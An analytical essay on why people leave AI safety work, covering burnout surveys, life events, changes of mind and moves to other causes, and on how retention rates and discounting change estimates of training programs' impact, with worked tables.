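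The survey is a weak basis for estimates about AI safety. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenberg said that each question had between 60 and 110 answers, because some questions were optional and some people didn't finish. Even with a random sample of 80, the 45% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. But participation was voluntary, and people who find the work hard may have been more interested in a survey about it. The published results also don't separate AI safety from animal welfare and the other causes. Burnout was self-reported, and Greenberg noted that people use the word to mean different things.

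Another bias, in the opposite direction, could lead to an underestimate of the share of all entrants who burn out. The survey covered people who still do this work, mostly aged 25 to 45 and with less than ten years in their field, so it excluded anyone who burned out and left before 2026.

The 45% is also much higher than any plausible yearly exit rate. It includes people who only considered working less, and it counts passing thoughts as well as serious plans. West's search for employees of effective altruism organizations suggested that between 5% and 17% leave such work each year. If Greenberg's respondents leave at the same rate, at most 11% to 38% of those who have considered cutting back or leaving will leave within a year. The true proportion is probably lower, since some people who leave will never have felt this kind of strain. Greenberg could measure it directly by contacting the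 same respondents a year later, if he has their contact details.

### The stakes or the working conditions

People who have discussed the survey disagree about whether the strain comes from thinking about catastrophe or from ordinary working conditions. Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, had spoken to therapists whose clients mostly work on existential risks. The therapists described people living in a constant low-level state of emergency. Such people may feel unable to stop working, or may keep checking the news for signs that things are getting worse. A senior program manager told the Generator participant that burnout can be common even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to justify a break.

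A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was skeptical of this explanation, partly because people find it flattering to believe that they suffer because their work is exceptionally important. The commenter suggested that the cause may instead be long hours, competition for status and an uncertain career, and had used an AI model to find comparable figures for early-career academics. One was that 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, compared with 45% in Greenberg's survey.

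The 51% is accurate, but the journal *Nature* polled its more than 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in June and July 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Six in ten thought the pandemic had damaged their career prospects. As in Greenberg's survey, respondents chose to take part, and most were in Europe or North America. *Nature*'s figure counts people who had considered leaving active research, while Greenberg's also includes those who had only considered cutting back. That should have made his figure higher, so the comparison gives no sign that work on existential risk is worse than a postdoc, though this may be because the pandemic raised *Nature*'s figure.

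Other comparisons have similar problems. *Factors associated with the mental health of early‐career dementia researchers* cites a review in which 27% of academic staff regularly experienced burnout. Greenberg's figure of 59% is more than twice as high, but it includes people who had any experience of burnout, not just regular burnout. Pitt, Taskin Alp and Shell (2021), in *The Mental Health Consequences of Work-Life and Life-Work Conflicts*, surveyed 215 postdocs in science and engineering, and most reported conflicts between work and life at home. This resembles the most common complaint in Greenberg's survey, difficulty switching off, although the postdocs' research was mostly unrelated to human extinction.

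Early-career academics may even be worse off by clinical measures. Dreisoerner and colleagues found that about 30% scored above the screening thresholds for psychological distress. At that rate, about 24 of Greenberg's 80 respondents would have scored that high, but he reported very few with an anxiety or depressive disorder. This is only weak evidence of a real difference, because a screening threshold also picks up many people whom a doctor wouldn't diagnose.

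A reader with an interest in mental health replied to the skeptical commenter that academics have low pay, too few permanent jobs and too many competitors. AI safety is comparatively well funded, the reader argued, so if its workers are equally distressed, the subject may be the cause. But many people in AI safety also depend on short contracts and uncertain grants, which weakens this argument. The subject and the working conditions could also both contribute, since someone who thinks the stakes are enormous may accept hours and insecurity that they would refuse in another job.

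Comparing workers within the field would be more informative than comparing them with academics. If people in permanent posts with reasonable hours burned out as often as people on three-month contracts, the stakes would look like a more important cause than working conditions. The cause matters to employers because better contracts and management would help with ordinary pressures, while fear of catastrophe may call for therapists who know the subject. As an example of how a general approach can fail, Greenberg said that therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for and against their worry, but someone who has studied AI risk for years has already done so and still finds the danger real.

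### Partners, children and moving away

Joey Savoie, whose record of 38 acquaintances is the best-known evidence of people leaving effective altruism, talked to many of those who had become less involved. Most had once been very confident that they would stay. Savoie found no single consistent reason, but thought that life events had been a large factor for many. These included leaving university for a job, moving to another city, changing workplace, marrying and having children. Savoie didn't say how many people gave each reason.

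To show how this happens without identifying anyone, Savoie combined several histories into a fictional student called Alice. Alice joins the movement at university, helps run its local group, pledges to donate and spends a summer working for one of its organizations. The group declines while she is away, and after a difficult academic year she never restarts it. She begins a relationship with someone who doesn't share her interest. After graduating she takes a consulting job, partly because her boyfriend's family would approve of it, and plans to donate instead. First she needs money to move out, then she wants six months of savings. She ends up giving a little over 1% of her income, although each decision along the way seemed reasonable when she made it.

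A fellow might leave AI safety for a software job, planning to return after a year of paying off debts, and then find more reasons to stay in it each year. An evaluator who asked for a single reason would probably record money, although by then a relationship and the loss of contact with former colleagues might matter more.

One commenter objected that "moved city" doesn't really explain an exit, since people can continue the same work elsewhere. A more informative explanation would be that someone moved, met nobody who shared their interest and lost motivation. David Moss, who had interviewed members of the movement for a research project, distinguished people who had joined because of friends from people who had held its beliefs all along. He expected the first group to be much more likely to drift away when their social circle changed. Many of the first group held senior staff positions.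 This could be a particular problem for AI safety in the Bay Area, where a person who moves away may lose their colleagues, housemates and most of their friends at once.

Having children is a poor indicator of whether someone has left. A parent who commented on Savoie's post said that for a year other members kept assuming the baby had ended the commenter's interest in having an impact, while nobody asked the child's father whether he wanted to stay at home. News of opportunities often spreads informally within the movement, so people who make this assumption may stop telling parents about jobs. The parents then do less, which seems to confirm the assumption. Savoie agreed that people read too much into parenthood, and didn't count it as drift when a couple who had always planned to have children rearranged their lives in the usual ways.

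Some people move for private reasons without leaving their field. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving explains that he is leaving the UK AI Security Institute to return to the Bay Area for family reasons, and that he will start a nonprofit for alignment research there. *Eukaryote skips town* describes leaving Washington, DC, and a conventional career in biosecurity policy after seven years in the city, partly for personal reasons, while remaining committed to biosecurity. Staying in the field after such a move may be harder for a recent fellow, who usually has to go where the jobs are, than for a researcher with Irving's record, who can start an organization where his family wants to live.

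People who change careers later in life have more to lose by relocating, since they may have a spouse with a job, children at school and friends in one place. The Generator participant is supervising a project through SPAR, the part-time research program, to interview people in AI safety about how the work has affected their relationships. The team also hopes to interview some of the interviewees' relatives, friends and former colleagues. About 20 interviews can't show how often relationships lead people to leave, but they could identify reasons to ask about in a larger survey.

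### Changes of mind

People can also leave because they no longer believe their work helps. In *changing the world for the worse*, the writer describes joining an effective altruism organization straight after college and quitting in November 2022, feeling "burned out and disillusioned". FTX collapsed that month, and OpenAI and Anthropic were beginning to compete at around the same time. The writer came to fear that the movement's support for AI safety had mainly sped up the development of more powerful AI, and has done no work of this kind since. Exhaustion, a scandal and doubts about the work all contributed to this exit, so a survey that allowed only one answer would misrepresent it.

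The author no longer wants to attempt anything with a large impact without being certain that the impact will be good. One reader accepted that the world might be better off if some AI safety people stopped working on AI, but thought certainty was far too high a bar. Another pointed out that people in AI safety often act for years on weak arguments without learning whether they were right. This reader also said that many have friends, or friends of friends, who work at frontier AI companies or otherwise gain from faster AI progress, which may bias their judgment towards plans that speed up that progress. The same reader recommended smaller projects with quick and visible results, which would allow someone with these doubts to stay in the field.

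Doubts about being needed can lead people to consider leaving, as doubts about the work can. In *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, a former cybersecurity worker describes quitting a job in the fall of 2022 to spend a year learning alignment research on a grant. ChatGPT came out two months later and interest in the field surged. Rejection emails from AI safety organizations then typically mentioned 400 to 700 applications for each job. The author could no longer easily justify continuing, because other talented people would do the work anyway. The author was close to leaving but was still applying for jobs and taking temporary ones at the time.

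The argument is reasonable, but only for jobs with many strong applicants. If an employer's second choice is almost as good as its first, the field loses little when the first choice withdraws. One reader replied that fewer than five people are working seriously on some important questions in AI policy, and another suggested using the author's cybersecurity experience to protect AI models from theft. The author also admitted that part of the attraction had been working on something important that almost nobody else had noticed. For people with that motive, the field's growth may be a reason to leave.

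In *Why I am no longer thinking about/working on AI safety*, Koch (2024) describes leaving the field because of a belief that people can permanently end their own suffering through methods developed over thousands of years, citing the Buddha as an example. Given this belief, Koch thinks putting AI safety first makes sense only if one's efforts are likely to change how AI turns out. Koch still considers AI a serious concern and acknowledges that people can pursue both aims at once, as Koch did for years.

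None of these three people stopped worrying because they decided AI was safe. Some people presumably reach that conclusion, but they have less reason to explain themselves on forums whose readers mostly disagree. Published accounts are therefore a poor guide to how common each kind of doubt is.

People who change their minds about methods may change roles without leaving the field. One technical researcher moved into policy and governance after repeatedly reconsidering how to reduce AI risk. Disappointment with an employer can be harder to interpret. According to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?*, Mrinank Sharma wrote when he left Anthropic that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our ...". Someone with that complaint might look for a better employer in AI safety or give up on the field.

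### Moves to other causes

Someone can also leave AI safety because they think they would do more good elsewhere. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra (2025) argued that a number of generalists, such as people good at operations, writing or conceptual research, should probably switch to biosecurity. Cotra put the existential risk from AI at roughly 20% to 30% and from biological threats at 1% to 3%, but thought biosecurity had far fewer people working on it and more straightforward work to do, especially compared with AI work outside technical safety.

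On these estimates, a generalist would have to be much more useful in biosecurity than in AI safety for the move to be worthwhile. At the middle of each range, the risk from AI is about 12 times the biological risk, so a generalist who could reduce the risk from AI by one part in a million would have to reduce the biological risk by more than 12 parts in a million. That is possible if AI safety has plenty of generalists and biosecurity has hardly any, but employers in AI safety also report a shortage of good ones.

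Field-building programs are making this move easier. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* reports that Pivotal has launched a biodefense fellowship and that BlueDot is helping to provide grants for people who want to change careers. Many of its author's friends and collaborators have moved into work on biological risks or into supporting it, but the essay gives no figure for how many came from AI safety. A program that trains people for both fields might count an alum who switches as a success, although by a strict definition that person has left AI safety.

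Other moves are just as hard to classify. AI researcher Andrew Critch explains in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* that expecting artificial general intelligence before the end of 2029 helped shape the decision to work on health technology. An evaluator reading a job title would probably record an exit from AI safety, but Critch chose the work partly in response to AI risk. Someone who campaigns for a halt to AI development counts as working in the field under AI Safety Camp's definition, but might not under one based on research. AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems could suffer or have interests, shares some methods and employers with AI safety but has a different aim.

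People also move into AI safety from other causes. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* says many people in the AI safety community have done significant animal welfare work. *the soul of ea is in trouble* suggests that the shift from effective altruism in general to AI safety is very large. If so, AI safety may gain more people from other causes than it loses to them. But that wouldn't show whether the alumni of a particular program had stayed.

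Neither these accounts nor the programs' published figures show how often alumni move to other causes. MATS and similar programs report how many alumni work in AI safety, and sometimes how many work on capabilities, but not how many of the rest work on pandemics or animal welfare. An alumni survey could measure this by asking those who have left the field what they do now and whether they still consider AI risk important.

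### Attempts to reduce these exits

Rethink Wellbeing, a mental health organization, runs groups in which participants guide one another through cognitive behavioral therapy, a treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. Its operations lead reported that the program could increase productivity by 4 to 8 hours a week, based on earlier groups of effective altruists and similar people. The lead didn't mention a comparison group, and people often join therapy when they feel unusually bad and would have improved somewhat anyway. Rethink Wellbeing planned to prioritize AI safety workers in its next groups, tentatively in November 2026, and could offer free places.

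Getting people to use such services may be harder than providing them. 80,000 Hours' *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* recommends Mental Health Navigator, which helps effective altruists find treatment and lists about 80 therapists and coaches. Yet one coach who had worked with the movement for nearly five years had received only about a dozen inquiries outside its conferences. Some people may not know about the services or may not find them suitable. One AI safety worker who had looked for a therapist found the existing lists not very helpful. Others put off getting help. In *Nature*'s poll, 23% of postdocs had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their work, and another 26% wanted help but hadn't yet looked for it.

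Greenberg's respondents who had tried therapy, medication or talking with friends or family were especially likely to find them helpful. Some respondents also said that starting concrete work on a problem had made them less anxious about it. Leaving AI safety might free these people from deadlines but make them more anxious, since they would still believe in the danger and no longer be doing anything about it.

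Better management might prevent some exits. One participant reported that several Generator residents had trouble with more senior people who didn't make their expectations clear or follow through on ordinary tasks. The participant thought that, because the stakes are so high, the field may reward people more for handling emergencies than for being reliable from week to week. Proposed remedies include training for managers, peer support groups and more generous mental health benefits. These would be fairly cheap to introduce, but their effect on retention in AI safety is unknown.

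The available results for these schemes cover productivity and what people found helpful, so they don't show whether anyone stayed in the field longer. A therapy program with more applicants than places could test this with a randomized trial, choosing participants by lot. But to detect a fall in the yearly exit rate from 10% to 5%, the trial would need about 435 people in each group, as would a comparison of two cohorts. That is 870 people in a field with an estimated 1,100 full-time staff. A more realistic trial, with about 160 people in each group, could detect a fall from 45% to 30% in the share considering cutting back or leaving. But its results would help estimate retention only if someone had also measured how often people who consider leaving actually leave.

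## How retention changes estimates of a program's impact

A program's impact depends on how long its participants work in AI safety, and on how long the same people would have worked there without it. In researcher-years per participant, this is

impact = Σ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] × v(t) × (1 − d)ᵗ

The sum runs over the years after the program, starting at t = 0. Its parts are:

- S₁(t), the share of participants who work in the field in year t. If they all enter immediately, this is the ordinary survival curve.
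- S₀(t), the share of the same people who would have been in the field that year without the program.
- v(t), the value of a year's work at that point in a career, where 1 is a typical researcher-year.
- d, the yearly discount. With a discount of 20%, work done a year from now counts for 80% as much as the same work done today.

Either curve can rise if people enter the field late. Published employment figures can be used to estimate only S₁, and they probably overestimate it, because people who leave the field are less likely to reply and many alumni finished recently.

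### People who would have entered anyway

Suppose a course persuades an accountant to enter AI safety, and nothing else would have. S₀ is zero, so every year the accountant stays adds to the program's impact. Over ten years, such recruits average 8.0 researcher-years each if 5% of those remaining leave after each year, but 5.4 if 15% do.

Without the course, a machine learning student might have entered the field a year later and still left on the same date. S₁ and S₀ then differ only in the first year, so the course adds one researcher-year, whether the student stays for three years or thirty.

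BlueDot Impact believes its 2022 course recruited most of a group of 20 people who had not planned to enter the field, and helped another 85 enter sooner. The table shows how many researcher-years these 105 people would add over ten years if all 20 were new recruits and the other 85 each entered one year early, and how many they would add if all 105 were new recruits.

| | 95% yearly retention | 85% yearly retention |
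|---|---|---|
| All 105 are new recruits | 843 | 562 |
| 20 are new and 85 enter a year early | 246 | 192 |

At 95% retention, counting every participant as a new recruit would overstate a program's impact more than threefold. Assuming 95% retention when the true rate was 85% would overstate it by only 28%.

Whether the student gains a year depends on why they leave. People who leave when they have children may well leave on the same date whenever they started, so starting a year earlier adds a year of work. But if the work exhausts someone after five years, starting earlier means leaving earlier, and the course only moves those five years forward. With a 20% annual discount, five years of work are worth 3.4 researcher-years if they begin now and 2.7 if they begin next year, a gain of 0.7.

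Programs can also help people stay longer, for example by finding them a better first job. If a program raised yearly retention from 85% to 90% among people who would have entered at the same time anyway, they would work an average of 1.2 more years in the field over the decade. That is slightly more than the program would add by bringing their entry forward by a year.

MATS aims mainly to help people become competent researchers sooner. In the discussion of Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Ryan Kidd attributed much of MATS's impact to researchers who might have entered the field anyway but would have taken much longer to become competent. Kidd thought that training a researcher takes a long time and that many people drop out along the way. When MATS surveyed its alumni, 10% said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to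 six months. These answers are about publications, so they don't show how much sooner people entered the field.

Nobody has published a direct measurement of S₀ for the main programs. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist, audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Programs that discuss the counterfactual rely on participants' guesses about what they would have done otherwise.

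Thomas-Walters adds that a new hire enlarges the field only if nobody equally good would have taken the job. The same reasoning applies to exits. If a junior researcher leaves and an equally good applicant starts a month later, the field loses about a month of work rather than the rest of a career. Senior researchers are harder to replace, so the field probably loses more when they leave.

### What later years are worth

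The more heavily an evaluator discounts future work, the less retention affects the estimate of a program's impact. The table shows the average number of researcher-years over ten years from someone who would not otherwise have entered the field. A discount of −20% means that each year's work is worth 20% more than the previous year's.

| Yearly discount | 95% retention | 85% retention | Advantage of higher retention |
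|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 19.3 | 10.9 | 77% |
| None | 8.0 | 5.4 | 50% |
| 3.5% | 7.0 | 4.8 | 45% |
| 20% | 3.9 | 3.1 | 27% |
| 30% | 2.9 | 2.5 | 20% |

Giving What We Can discounts future donations by 3.5% a year, so its estimates depend heavily on how long people keep giving. Whitfield values a pledge with a sum much like the one above, multiplying average donations by the share of members still recording them and by the discount. The charity's previous evaluation found that average donations per member held steady over time. Replacing that steady average with one that falls over time cut the estimated value of a pledge by about 35%, before other changes to the method.

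The charity then multiplies the result by 33%, its estimate of the share of donations that would not have happened without it. This is simpler than drawing a separate S₀ curve, but the same percentage could result if a third of members would never have given without the charity or if a larger group would have started giving later.

Retention matters more if researchers become more productive with experience, which counteracts the effect of the discount. If a researcher's first two years are worth half as much as later ones, the advantage of 95% retention over 85% rises from 27% to 36% with a 20% discount, because people who leave early have done mostly their least productive work.

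An average retention rate also doesn't show who leaves. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit, who has worked on the ML4Good training program, thought that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If those three account for exactly half the impact and the other 12 contribute equally, a program that keeps 12 of the 15 has 80% retention but could have lost half of the group's potential impact or only an eighth, depending on which three left. Another commenter raised the possibility of such uneven impact, and Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest participants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help.

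### The Center for AI Safety's model

The most detailed published model of this kind was built for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and runs field-building programs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

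The model multiplies seven factors together and adds up the result over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = ∫ labor × job type × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI dt

The model runs this calculation once with the program and once without, then takes the difference. It explicitly includes the chance of staying, but in the AI profession rather than in AI safety. A safety researcher who starts training more powerful models therefore still counts as having stayed. The model accounts for such moves through the relevance factor, and it assumes that some students shift to less relevant research after finishing a PhD. An evaluator who used a retention rate for AI safety as the chance of staying, without changing the relevance factor, could count the same departures twice.

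In the model, the chance of staying in the field follows an S-shaped curve over the 60 years. Such a curve normally falls slowly at first and faster later, but in Giving What We Can's records, the share of people keeping their pledge falls fastest at the start. If safety careers are more like the pledges, the model includes too few early exits.

It applies the chance of staying together with productivity and the time discount. The combined effect on each program's QARYs per million dollars is very large:

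| Program | Before these three adjustments | After them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, for high school students) | 340 | 4.7 | About 70-fold |
| MLSS (a summer course for undergraduates) | 1,000 | 19 | About 50-fold |
| Student group at a leading university | 2,800 | 140 | About 20-fold |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 18,000 | 340 | About 50-fold |

Most of this reduction probably comes from the discount, which is 20% a year. For a student who begins research eight years from now and continues for 52 years, always at peak productivity, the discount alone reduces those 52 years to 0.84, a 62-fold cut. Late exits have little effect on the total at that rate. If everyone stopped after 15 years of research, the discounted total would fall by less than 4%.

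The argument for such a steep discount is that young research areas often grow exponentially, so early work can shape much of what follows. The model's example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, which might now have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. On this view, even a 30% discount rate is plausible, and expecting powerful AI soon would be another reason for a high rate. Others think the most useful research will need more advanced AI systems, which would justify a low or negative discount rate and make retention more important.

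How much impact is lost when someone leaves the field early depends on their job. In the model, a year of a professor's work counts as 10 scientist-years, and a year of an engineer's or PhD student's work counts as 0.1. After graduation, the average PhD student is expected to contribute about 0.67 scientist-years per year. Five years of doctoral research count as 0.5, which is less than one average year afterwards. Someone who leaves at graduation has therefore contributed very little by this measure, although they would have been counted as in the field in any survey taken during their PhD.

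The relevance of the research affects the estimate even more. Plausible disagreements about which research matters can change a program's estimated impact a thousandfold, while the change in retention in the earlier table changes it by at most 77%. The model also covers only technical research, so a researcher who moves into AI governance stops adding to the total while still working in AI safety.

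These numbers are mostly quick first guesses, adjusted to be consistent with one another. A reader who looked through the public code found every ability parameter set to 1, although the post gives some researchers an ability of 10, so it makes sense to check the code's values before trying a different exit rate.

### Recalculating AI Safety Camp's impact

In January 2024, Sam Holton of Arb Research used the same unit for AI Safety Camp. Holton assumed that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would contribute 10 QARYs:

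10 ÷ $30,000 = 333 QARYs per $1 million

Joel Becker replied that this was much too optimistic. The center's model counts engineers at a tenth of the value of scientists, and with its 20% discount even an endless career is worth only five years of work today. Holton then assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists, ignored the engineers, and valued ten years of work at 4.5:

333 × 0.45 ÷ 2 ≈ 75 QARYs per $1 million

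Holton added that the true figure would be lower because many participants take time to enter the field. A three-year delay would halve it.

The estimate of 75 still assumes that everyone stays for the full ten years. It falls to 65 with 95% yearly retention and to 51 with 85%. After a three-year delay, those figures become 33 and 26. Retention matters, but less than the two corrections Becker suggested.

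The original 333 is close to the center's final estimate for the undergraduate stipends, 340, and not to its estimate for MLSS, 19, as Holton thought. The corrected 75 would fall between MLSS and the student group. But ranking the camp among those programs would be a mistake, because Holton's calculation implicitly assumes that everyone has average ability and works on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, whereas the center's model varies both.

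### Recruiting people and keeping them

In the long run, halving the exit rate does as much for the size of the field as doubling recruitment. If 300 people enter each year and 10% leave, the workforce eventually settles at 3,000, where 300 exits balance 300 entries. If only 5% leave, it settles at 6,000. But the difference takes decades to develop when the field starts from nothing:

| Years since the start | Workforce with 10% exits | Workforce with 5% exits | Difference |
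|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,229 | 1,357 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,954 | 2,408 | 23% |
| 20 | 2,635 | 3,849 | 46% |
| Eventually | 3,000 | 6,000 | 100% |

Doubling recruitment to 600 a year would double the workforce from the first year. Even in a field that already has 3,000 people, doubling recruitment would bring the total to about 4,230 after five years, compared with about 3,680 from halving exits.

Keeping people could still be cheaper than replacing them. In that field of 3,000, halving exits would keep an extra 150 people in the first year. Arb used a figure of about $40,000 per new researcher, so 150 replacements would cost about $6 million. A scheme that halved exits would be cheaper if it cost less than $2,000 for each of the 3,000 people. That might pay for some coaching or therapy, but not for longer contracts, and no scheme has been shown to halve exits. The comparison also assumes that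 a new recruit is as valuable as the experienced person who would have left.

The result also depends on who pays the salaries. Arb estimated that funding an independent researcher for a year costs about $80,000. If a company or government pays for the later work, a program's funder spends $40,000 once, which comes to $5,000 per researcher-year at 95% retention and $7,500 at 85%. If the same funder pays for everything, the costs per researcher-year are about $85,000 and $87,500. Retention then changes the cost by only 3%, because the funder pays for every extra year that people stay.

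Kidd objected to comparing the two costs because a funder can't support good researchers unless somebody has trained them. Kidd thought a shortage of training and mentors limited the number of new researchers more than a lack of money did. If so, keeping someone who can supervise others also helps with recruitment, an effect the simple workforce model leaves out.

Giving What We Can divides credit between recruiting members and retaining them. Of the $15,000 it expects to gain from a new pledge, it credits $10,000 to whoever persuaded the person to pledge and $5,000 to its own efforts to keep members giving. The split prevents the charity and its partners from counting the same money twice. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* concludes that the charity should consider doing more to keep members from dropping out. A fellowship and an organization that later supports its alumni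 could divide credit for researcher-years the same way.

### If powerful AI arrives soon

Expectations about AI progress affect how many future years an evaluator should count. In the 2026 discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd wrote that AGI was only a few years away on a median estimate. Andrew Critch expected it before the end of 2029. If human safety research stops being useful at that point, because AI does it better or because it is too late, long careers lose much of their advantage:

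| Years in which human research is useful | Researcher-years at 95% retention | At 85% retention | Advantage of higher retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 11% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 22% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 50% |
| 30 | 15.7 | 6.6 | 137% |

Nobody knows when human research will stop being useful, so an evaluator could use a yearly probability instead of a fixed date. A 20% chance each year gives a median of about three years, close to Kidd's estimate, and has the same effect as a 20% annual discount. An evaluator who already discounts by 20% because early work shapes the field would need to apply both. Each year's work would then be worth 64% of the previous year's, and higher retention would add only 16% to a recruit's impact over ten years.

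Short timelines also favor people who can contribute quickly. Kidd estimated that MATS's most important results, such as new organizations and alumni in leading roles, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the program. If only three years remain, that delay could take up half of them. In the Center for AI Safety's model, the student group ranks first when future work is discounted very heavily, because it includes PhD students, who start research sooner than undergraduates.

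Automation could instead make the final years the most valuable. Hiring managers interviewed by MATS said that senior engineers got much more out of AI agents than junior ones. Suppose that agents double the value of a safety researcher's work every year for five years, after which AI needs no human help. Higher retention would then raise impact by 40%, compared with 22% if every year were worth the same. Almost half of the value would come in the fifth year, when 81% of entrants would still be in the field at the higher retention rate and 52% at the lower one.

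The same managers expected demand for junior technical staff to fall. If it does, an evaluator would need to lower S₁ for recent entrants and also change the value of each year.

### What leavers do next

So far, the calculations give no value to anything people do after leaving AI safety. A former researcher who works on preventing pandemics may still do a great deal of good, and one who trains more powerful models may do harm. Let u be the average value of a leaver's year, measured in typical safety researcher-years. For recruits who would otherwise have done neither good nor harm, each year's value becomes

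S₁(t) × v(t) + [1 − S₁(t)] × u

With v(t) set to 1 and no discount, the totals over ten years are:

| Average value of a leaver's year | 95% retention | 85% retention |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 0 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| −0.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| −1 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

The higher retention rate raises impact by only 17% if leavers' later work averages half the value of safety research, but it more than doubles impact if that work averages half as much harm as safety research does good. Average harm could be that high even if only one in five leavers did any, provided each did as much harm per year as 2.5 safety researchers do good and the rest had no effect.

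MATS estimated in 2023 that one safety researcher offsets 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, which implies a u of −0.1 to −0.2 for someone who joins typical capabilities work. Even if every leaver did this work, a recruit's total at 85% retention would fall only from 5.4 to between 4.4 and 4.9. A few alumni who made important advances at frontier AI companies could have a much larger effect, so an evaluator would do better to examine each of those careers than to rely on an average.

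An evaluator should also compare leavers' later work with what they would otherwise have done. Suppose someone spends five years in AI safety and the next five in capabilities work, with u at −0.2. The ten years count as 5 − 1 = 4 researcher-years. If the person would otherwise have been an accountant, the program added 4 researcher-years. If they would otherwise have spent all ten years on capabilities, it added 6, because it replaced five years of harmful work with safety work.
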